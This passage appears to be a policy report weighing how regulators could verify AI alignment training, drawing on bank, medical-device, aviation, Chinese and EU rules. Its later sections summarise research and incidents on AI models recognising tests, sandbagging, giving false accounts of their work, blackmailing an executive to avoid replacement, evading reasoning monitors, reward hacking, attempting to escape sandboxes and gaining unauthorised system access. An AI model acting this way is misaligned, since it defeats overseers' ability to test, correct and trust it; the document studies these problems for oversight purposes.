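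The exclusion makes technical sense because the guidance concerns numerical estimates, which people can compare with numerical results, and a written summary has no single correct value. SR 11-7 was similarly limited to models with quantitative output, although it added that banks should also rigorously control their more qualitative methods. Rules written for a fast-changing technology might also keep banks doing checks that no longer make sense.

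But new kinds of systems usually need more checking, and the exclusion leaves banks with the least specific advice about the systems they and their supervisors understand least. SR 26-2 says only that a bank's existing risk management should determine the right controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. This may work at a bank with strong reviewers, but it gives a bank with weaker ones little to follow.

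The OCC said in April 2026 that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. The request would only collect comments, so the agencies would still have to decide whether AI needs guidance or binding rules, and whether to write them as broad principles or specific requirements.

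### Predictions that soon meet their results

The Basel test works as well as it does because a trading model makes about 250 predictions a year, and the actual result for each is known the next day. That result is a sum of money that the bank has to calculate anyway. A supervisor can therefore score the model without understanding how it works, and a bank can discover that a fashionable method is worse than the one it replaced.

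Many other bank models lack this advantage. A bank may have to wait years to see how well a model predicted mortgage defaults, and the severe recession assumed in a model of losses may never happen. Under SR 11-7, a bank that lacked the data for a proper comparison was supposed to pay more attention to the model's limits, tell senior managers about them and consider restricting the model's use. Supervisors then rely on the quality of the argument and of the people who challenge it, much as regulators do in aviation.

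A frontier developer could make some predictions of the first kind. Before releasing a model, it could estimate how many times in the next month its monitoring will catch the model giving a false account of its work, and a regulator could score a series of such estimates. The score would cover only the false accounts that the monitoring caught, so an estimate could look accurate even if other deceptions went unnoticed. A bank's trading losses, by contrast, appear in its accounts whether or not its risk model predicted them.

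## Which rules already say how a machine-learning model must be trained?

Several regulators have begun to write rules about how models are trained. In the United States, the FDA can approve a company's plan for retraining the model in a medical device before the company carries it out. European aviation bodies are adapting software assurance to models that learn from data. China has published pass marks for chatbots' training data and answers. All three regimes include clauses on both method and results, but they differ in who chooses the method and how binding the rules are.

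### Retraining a medical device under an approved plan

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must normally apply to FDA again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than a machine-learning model, which the company may want to retrain whenever it has more data. In December 2022 Congress created an exception that lets FDA approve a list of planned changes along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new application.

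The list is part of a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the company should describe each change, write a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

The protocol is the part that governs training. In it, the company describes how it will collect and label new data and keep test data out of training. The company also specifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data. It sets the tests and pass marks in advance. If the retrained model fails, the company must record the failure and not release the change, although it may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. The protocol also covers how the company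 will release the update, tell users about it and monitor the results.

The company, rather than FDA, proposes the training method, and must follow it once FDA has authorised the plan. A significant departure will probably require a new application, and the law generally treats a device changed without one as adulterated, as it does a drug made by improper methods. In effect, the company drafts a design standard that applies only to itself. The pass marks, which the company also proposes, are performance standards.

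The guidance is not binding, but FDA can put similar requirements into a regulation for a particular type of device. In June 2026 it did this for software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images (*Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, Federal Register, 2026). The manufacturer must describe its training data and how people labelled them. It must test the software on separate data, with enough patients from each important group to estimate performance for that group. It must also document the changes it plans to make to the software and how it will develop and check them. The regulation sets no numerical pass mark, and a single figure would be unlikely to suit every organ and measurement.

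Most companies have not used the new route yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan. Some plans allow substantial changes. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes one for Clarius OB AI, which estimates the age and weight of a fetus from ultrasound images. The plan lists four changes, including one to the model's architecture.

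### One update to a lung-scan program

The program Fibresolve examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. FDA authorised the first version in 2024. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency authorised a change control plan for Fibresolve on 7 November 2025.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the plan. One of its authors is the chief executive of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. The first version used only the scan. For the second, the company added another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its output with the original network's. If any of the extra information is missing, the program uses the first version.

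The company trained the new network on the patients it had used to develop version 1, and tested both versions on 300 other patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The update's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it flags) had to be above 30%, and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears) above 80%. The update also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning the company had to rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of more than ten percentage points on either measure.

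| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Pass mark | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | Above 30% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | Above 80% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since even the lower ends of the intervals are far above −10. But it caught only three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, which could be luck. The company only had to show that the update was not much worse than the original.

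A margin like this could let a device decline in small steps. With this much data, an update could score about four points lower on sensitivity and still pass, so three updates in a row could lower sensitivity by about 12 points. FDA's guidance addresses this by recommending that companies compare each new version with the original as well as the latest one.

Reusing the test is harder to defend. The company judged version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. If a company keeps testing updates on the same patients and releases whichever scores best, it will gradually select models that suit those particular patients, even if it never trains on them. FDA also warned in its *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not hold for newer equipment. New patients would make a better test, but finding them takes time, and much of the plan's appeal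 is that it saves time.

The test was possible because doctors had already established each patient's diagnosis. They had discussed every case and had surgical tissue samples for about 95% of them.

### Learning assurance in European aviation

Neural networks can't meet DO-178C's traceability objectives, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and training process, and that the model will work on inputs that were not in its training data.

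In the earlier example of a network that spots debris on a runway, the engineers first define how well it must perform and the conditions in which it must work, such as the weather, the light and the types of runway. They collect images that represent those conditions, label the debris, and divide the images into sets for training, tuning and final testing. They choose a network design and a training algorithm, record their reasons, and train the network. After testing it on the reserved images, they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. They then have to test it again, because the conversion may round the weights and change the network's behaviour. People independent of the developers check the data and the training along the way.

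The final test measures generalisation, the ability to perform well on new inputs. Suppose the network misses debris in 0.1% of its training images. This shows very little, because it may have memorised them. On 10,000 new images that all contain debris, it misses 100, or 1%. If those images are a random sample of what the network will meet in service, the engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate there will be below about 1.2%. Testing on images of dry runways would not support the same claim about snow, however many images were used.

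A miss rate of 1.2% is also far above the one in a billion that regulators want for catastrophic failures, so other systems or the crew would have to catch what the network misses. EASA is starting with uses that keep people closely involved. Its first proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

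Like DO-178C, learning assurance leaves most technical choices to the developer. It requires some specific procedures, such as keeping the test data separate and having someone independent check the work. It also sets requirements for the results of intermediate steps. For example, the data must cover all the intended conditions. The performance target for the finished network comes from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, so it can differ between uses.

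According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA's first proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Much alignment training instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's own behaviour produces the data it learns from, so engineers can't collect and check a complete training set beforehand. The industry committee working on the matching technical standard has left reinforcement learning to a separate paper on gaps in that standard. EUROCAE lists the paper as due on 30 June 2027.

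The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US standards organisation, began work on it in 2019. EUROCAE at one point expected to publish ED-324 by the end of 2025, but by August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. That June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development.

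EASA published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment. It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The specifications are not binding until EASA adopts final texts. A committee that needs agreement among manufacturers and authorities in many countries understandably takes this long, but a frontier developer may release several generations of models in the same period.

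### China's pass marks for data and answers

Chinese regulators have set numerical requirements for both training data and outputs. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. It grew out of TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that already covered training data, models and safety measures (AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*).

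The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The list therefore serves political censorship as well as aims that most countries share. Two of the risks, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice, and the data rules do not cover them.

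| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
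| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text. The other pass marks and the sample sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The standard also requires some specific methods. A company must filter all its data before training. It must train and test its annotators, the people who label data, and nobody may review a label they wrote. A reviewer must approve every label used for safety training. These reviews resemble the second-person check in drug factories. The standard is much looser about how the company trains the model. The company must treat safety as one of the main measures of quality during training, but the standard gives fine-tuning on safety data only as an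 example of how it may improve safety.

In some ways the tests are well designed. They include questions a model should answer as well as questions it should refuse, so a model that refused everything would fail all the questions it should answer. Those must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The question banks must also change at least once a month.

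The pass marks are lenient, however. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, whereas the illustrative rule on deception earlier allowed only one false account in 1,000 tasks. The questions deliberately cover the listed risks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer bad answers. If a model scores exactly 90% on a sample of 1,000 questions, its true rate of acceptable answers is uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

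The software check on training data may also be partly circular. Companies may filter their data with keyword lists and classification models, which sort content into categories, and the appendix suggests the same kinds of tools for the check. If a company uses the same program for both, the check will miss whatever the filter missed. The check by people can catch those mistakes, but it has the lower pass mark.

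Testing a model's answers raises a similar problem. The standard suggests that a company use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. The model may do well on similar questions without being safer in general. FDA's rule is stricter, because it requires test data to stay separate from training data.

"GB/T" marks a national standard as recommended, not compulsory, and the seller's listing for *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) describes it as recommended. The binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about an earlier draft, calls the requirements a supporting document that makes those measures more specific. According to its text, the standard also supports the official filing and registration of services with "public opinion–shaping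 attributes". Although the standard is only recommended, a company that needs to file has a strong reason to meet it because officials may use it to judge the company. US banks had a similar reason to follow the 2011 guidance on models.

It is hard to say what the standard has achieved. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. A company's test results would not settle the question, because the company builds the question banks itself. An outside body could provide better evidence by testing models from before and after November 2025 on questions the developers had never seen.

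### Europe's data duties and the limits of screening

The EU's AI Act also regulates the data used to train AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in some medical devices. Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10 therefore sets both a procedure for the company to follow and results for the dataset to meet, but it gives no percentages, so a company and an inspector can disagree about how representative the data must be.

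The duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act also has an equivalent of FDA's change control plan. A company that substantially changes a high-risk system must have it assessed again, unless it defined the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

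A rule about data is attractive because data exist before the model does, and an inspector can read a sample without understanding neural networks. Some harms also come directly from the data. A model can't repeat a private phone number it was never given, and a diagnostic program trained only on data from men may work poorly for women.

Screening is a much weaker protection against a model that deceives its supervisors. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data that passes a safety screen can still make a model misaligned. Screening also does not prevent rewards from favouring work that only looks right.

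Sampling can miss rare problems in training data, just as it can in a drug factory. If someone planted 1,000 harmful documents among a billion, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of them, and the dataset would easily pass the Chinese limits. The standard partly accounts for this danger by separately requiring companies to inspect the model itself for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

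### What do these regimes have in common?

The medical and aviation rules apply to models with narrow uses. Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one disease, and the runway network detects one kind of object. Experts can determine the right answer for each test case, and the developer can describe the conditions of use well enough to collect a representative sample. A plan approved in advance works here because the model's purpose stays the same when the model is changed. FDA requires planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

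China's standard covers general-purpose chatbots, but most of the harms it lists are visible in the chatbots' answers. A reader with the list can usually decide whether an answer promotes terrorism or insults an ethnic group, even if the borderline cases are political. The reader does not need to know how the model produced the answer or what it did beforehand.

Deception of a supervisor is harder to test for. If a model has just written a large program and reports that all its tests passed, an inspector can't tell from the report alone whether it is true. The inspector would have to find out what the model did, on a task that may be too long or too difficult to check. A frontier developer could still write an FDA-style plan in which it describes how it will retrain the model and keep the test data separate, and promises not to release a version that fails. This would go further than California's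 SB 53, which doesn't prescribe a training method. But the plan would also need a pass mark for honesty and a test with known correct answers.

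## Can the results of alignment training be measured well enough for a legal test?

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and behavioural tests measure what it will do when people use it. A model may be able to break into a bank's computers and still never do so without permission. A law about the results of alignment training would mostly need behavioural tests, which are harder to turn into legal thresholds than capability tests, and even capability is becoming harder to measure.

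### Why capability thresholds are more workable

A single success can settle a question about capability. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network without help has that ability. Testers can also try to bring out its best performance with better tools, more time or extra training. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have missed the right approach or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Behaviour is even harder to measure, because a legal test would have to establish how often the model behaves as required across every situation in which people will use it. One honest report from a model is very little evidence of how often it will report honestly.

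Capability thresholds also suit a law because crossing one usually triggers precautions, such as tighter security. A false alarm costs the developer some money, so a legislature can set the threshold low and accept a few false alarms.

Developers already use thresholds this way. OpenAI decided that its model GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response. One of the self-improvement tests measured how much the model could cut the time needed to train a small language model, a result that a tester can check with a clock.

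Different testers can still reach different results. OpenAI's tests for biological threats showed very little progress since the previous model, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. The evaluators may also have tested different skills.

### Capability is getting harder to measure

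METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of general capability. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

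The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that testers are running out of tasks that models fail, which they need to find where a model's success rate falls to half. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's time horizon lay between 5 and 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, regulators could not have determined whether the model had crossed it.

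The statistical method also affects the estimates more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had cut its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Adding harder tasks helps but is expensive. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of work before it tests any models.

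Some important tasks also have no answer that a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to grade such tasks, so the results take longer to produce and are easier to dispute.

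Scores on well-defined tasks can differ greatly from success in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. METR's 27 hours and OpenAI's 46% come from different tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other, but a threshold would need to specify the tasks as well as the number of hours.

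A developer and its evaluator can also disagree about a threshold that the developer wrote. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. Anthropic had updated that threshold in the same Risk Report. A company can revise its own threshold if it proves unclear, but a developer bound by a statute would have to comply with the existing wording or argue about it in court.

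### What 10,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 tasks, checks the model's account of each one, and finds none that are false. The rule used earlier for aircraft software gives 95% confidence that the true rate of false accounts is below 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, a rate just under that limit would produce nearly 300,000 false accounts. To lower the limit to 3 in a billion, the developer would need a billion tests with no false accounts.

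Even the weaker claim holds only if the test tasks are a fair sample of real use. Suppose they represent 99% of it, and the other 1% consists of tasks that nobody thought to include. The tests say nothing about the model's behaviour on those. In the worst case it gives a false account every time, so the overall limit is

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103

or about 10 million false accounts in a billion uses. Running another million tests of the original kind would barely change that figure, because nearly all of it comes from the missing 1%.

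An inspector can test a model for deception only on tasks that people or programs can check. A model could therefore have a perfect record on the test and still deceive often on tasks that nobody can check.

Small decisions about how to run a test also affect the score. Anthropic has warned that results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions or rearrange the answers, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It also warned that a model may respond well to the first message of a conversation but badly by the fifth, so a test with one question per conversation would miss the failure. A statute that sets only a pass mark would leave these choices to whoever runs the test, and a developer would prefer the version that gives its model a higher score.

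### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal of text about how people test AI.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which came from tests. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats. This is a problem for a deception test, which would mostly use agent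 tasks.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told it to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers did not control which belief the model stated. But an inspector who saw only the runs where the model said it was being tested would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the other group by a factor of about eight.

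An attempt to train the misbehaviour away provides better evidence of cause. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 sets of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert action by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers then varied whether the models treated the situation as a test, and the models took fewer covert actions when they did. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the trained models being better at detecting tests. This is a problem for a regulator, because the measured effect was large but nobody could say how much of it would persist in real use.

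Those models are now old, and the problem has probably grown. In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. He adds that the predecessor already recognised tests often, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counting explicit mentions underestimates how often this happens.

A model that recognises most tests can pass them all and still fail more often in real use than the results suggest. Suppose a model gives a false account in one real task in 1,000, but recognises 99% of tests and is always honest in those. Its failure rate under test is one in 100,000, so it has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. A billion real uses would then produce a million false accounts, over three times the limit that 10,000 clean tests seemed to support. Only the 100 or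 so tests that the model didn't recognise measured how it behaves in real use, and 100 clean tests support a limit of 3%. In practice the inspector can't correct for this, because nobody knows how many tests the model recognised.

### The search for a hidden objective

If a model's answers can't be trusted to reveal its objective, an inspector might learn more from its weights and training data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, including by exploiting errors in how those models score answers. They first trained it on invented documents that described such errors. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited errors that nobody had rewarded it for exploiting.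 The researchers then trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth failed, as it could only send the model questions and read its answers, like an outside customer.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into components, many of which match recognisable concepts. Components connected with reward models' errors gave investigators something to search for in the data, and the invented documents they found there explained the rest.

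The experiment supports giving inspectors more than the finished model, but the evidence is thin. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. All three successful teams had both weights and data, so the results don't show how much each kind of access contributed. The task was also easier than a real one in one important way, because the researchers had planted documents that described the behaviour. If an objective develops through thousands of slightly faulty rewards, there might be no document that describes it.

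Records of training can help in that case too. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes for about a month to its live training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, and reviewed them. More than 10% had faults, such as broken tasks or ways to earn the reward without doing the work, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026). The company then trained a model on 80 environments where cheating had occurred or looked possible. In simulations, that model tried to escape its restricted computer, attack other systems and change its own reward. It had shown no comparable behavior before this training.

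This is an early version of the link between process and result that drug manufacturers measure. It gives inspectors a reason to count faulty rewards, although training a model only on bad environments doesn't show how much harm results when one environment in ten is faulty. An outcome test would not have revealed how many rewards were faulty. It would also have missed several other faults that Anthropic disclosed in August and Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

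Evaluators already use evidence about how a model was developed to decide how far to trust a test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

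One of Anthropic's main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the training processes it used, and its tests of the models' alignment. So Anthropic relies on evidence about process as well as outcomes. But these four reasons are not fully independent. If models recognise tests, Anthropic may have misjudged the earlier models as well as the new ones. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

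Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as ITmedia notes in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

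They were much more critical of the evidence about behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed because the model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. This matters to a legislature because the conclusion that the model is safe would no longer hold for a later model that had that ability. METR's November figures suggest that this could happen quickly. A finding that alignment training had worked would last longer, but METR did not think the evidence could establish it.

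Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risks, the company also gave METR an internal critique and let it interview key employees. In November 2026 Anthropic did redact the most important evidence from a separate METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, even though four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access depends on company policy and falls far short of the independence of bank examiners. A law that relied on outside evaluators would have to give them a right to the evidence.

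### Can better tests solve the problem?

Regulators fixed the airbag and diesel tests, so defenders of outcome tests can argue that AI tests will improve too. These defenders have four main proposals.

**Interpretability**, the study of a model's internal workings, might show whether the model recognised that it was being tested. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests and found that the model sometimes misbehaved more. An inspector who repeats a test this way gets a second result that may be closer to how the model behaves outside tests. But the method works only if researchers have found the right patterns, and suppressing them may also affect the model in other ways. At present, inspectors can use interpretability to find leads and expose a suspicious difference between two results, but they can't use it to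 certify that a model has no harmful objective.

Hidden tests prevent a developer from training on the questions, but they don't stop a model from recognising a new question as a test. A regulator could do better by building tests from records of real use, with the users' permission and after removing private details. This works well for chat. For an agent that sends emails and runs programs, however, the tester must simulate everything the agent interacts with, and a mistake in the simulation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

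**Monitoring in use** is the closest equivalent to measuring exhaust on the road, because it records real behaviour. The developer can estimate how much a monitor misses by running two that work differently. Suppose one finds 40 false accounts and the other finds 30, with 20 found by both. The second monitor caught half of the first one's cases, so it probably catches about half of all cases. Since it found 30, the total would be about 60. Together the monitors found 50, so they missed about ten. If the best-hidden deceptions escape both monitors, however, the true total is higher. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so a falling count could mean the model had become harder to catch.

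**Incident counts** are useful because serious incidents often leave traces outside the company, but the counts still depend on how hard the company looks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

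Anthropic searched for incidents much more thoroughly than any law required, and one still went unnoticed for about seven months. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't search has less to report. These cases also complicate the idea that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that correctly recognises most tests may still do real damage if it mistakes the real world for a test.

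### Outcomes that a law could use now

Some results are already clear enough to have legal consequences, provided that the law doesn't treat them as proof that alignment training worked.

| Outcome | Legal consequence it could support | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a set level of dangerous capability | Stronger security, monitoring and outside review | Tests that the regulator can replace as models improve |
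| The model answers listed harmful requests, or refuses harmless ones | A pass mark for public release | Hidden questions of both kinds |
| The model enters an outside system without permission | A report, an investigation and possibly a penalty | Complete logs and a duty to search them |
| The company's monitors miss violations that the inspector planted | An order to improve the monitors or restrict the model's use | Permission to plant violations in real work |

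The second row resembles China's standard for chatbots, which also uses both kinds of question. In the post Ryan describes, Anthropic gives another reason to include both: a model that simply refuses to engage fails a person in crisis. The last row is a performance standard for the company's supervision, like the earlier rule that human raters must catch planted errors. Supervision is easier to score than the model's honesty because the inspector knows exactly how many violations there were. Inspectors would have to make the violations realistic, since monitors may catch obvious ones and miss subtle ones.

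The law would also have to specify when to test. METR's June 2026 progress report argues that, for detecting misalignment, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. A company-wide assessment can also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

Regulators cannot yet treat meeting a limit on deception in real use, such as the one false account in 1,000 in the earlier example, as proof that a model is safe. They could still stop the release of a model that exceeds the limit. If a model deceives its supervisors in five tests out of 1,000, it is capable of deceiving them and will sometimes do so, while a model with no failures has given much weaker evidence that it won't. But a developer whose model fails will want to train it until it passes, which may only teach it to recognise the test. After a failure, the regulator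 would therefore need new tests that the developer has not seen and records of what the developer changed in training.

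## Is any method of supervising AI training proven enough to be compulsory?

If regulators can't reliably test whether a model deceives its supervisors, a legislature might instead require a method of supervising training that makes deception less likely. No current method has enough evidence to justify such a requirement. Debate, one such method, has improved training on mathematics problems, but nobody has shown that it makes a frontier model more honest about its own work. Small changes in how a developer runs it can also remove the benefit.

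### What a legislator would need to know

Before making a method compulsory, a legislator would need to know that it reduces the relevant harm, here deception rather than arithmetic errors. The method must also work on models stronger than the ones researchers tested, because the law will apply to next year's models. Drafters must be able to describe it precisely enough that a company can't leave out the part that makes it effective. It must also remain a good method until the law can be changed.

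Heat sterilisation of drugs meets all these conditions, partly because the bacteria it has to kill change little from year to year. AI models, however, become more capable each year, and training rewards them for whatever their supervisor approves of.

### Human feedback and written principles

Human feedback would be the easiest method to require, because developers already use it. But people may prefer an answer because it is long or persuasive, or because it agrees with them (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*), and the model then learns to write such answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which some kinds of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, grew stronger after this training. Most of that evidence is observational, so it doesn't settle whether the rewards or the training algorithm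 caused the increase. A law requiring human feedback would mostly require what companies already do, and it wouldn't help with work that people can't check.

A method often called constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgements with AI feedback based on written principles. In the original version, as *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces pairs of answers, and a second model picks the less harmful one in each pair according to a principle drawn at random, which supplies the reward for further training.

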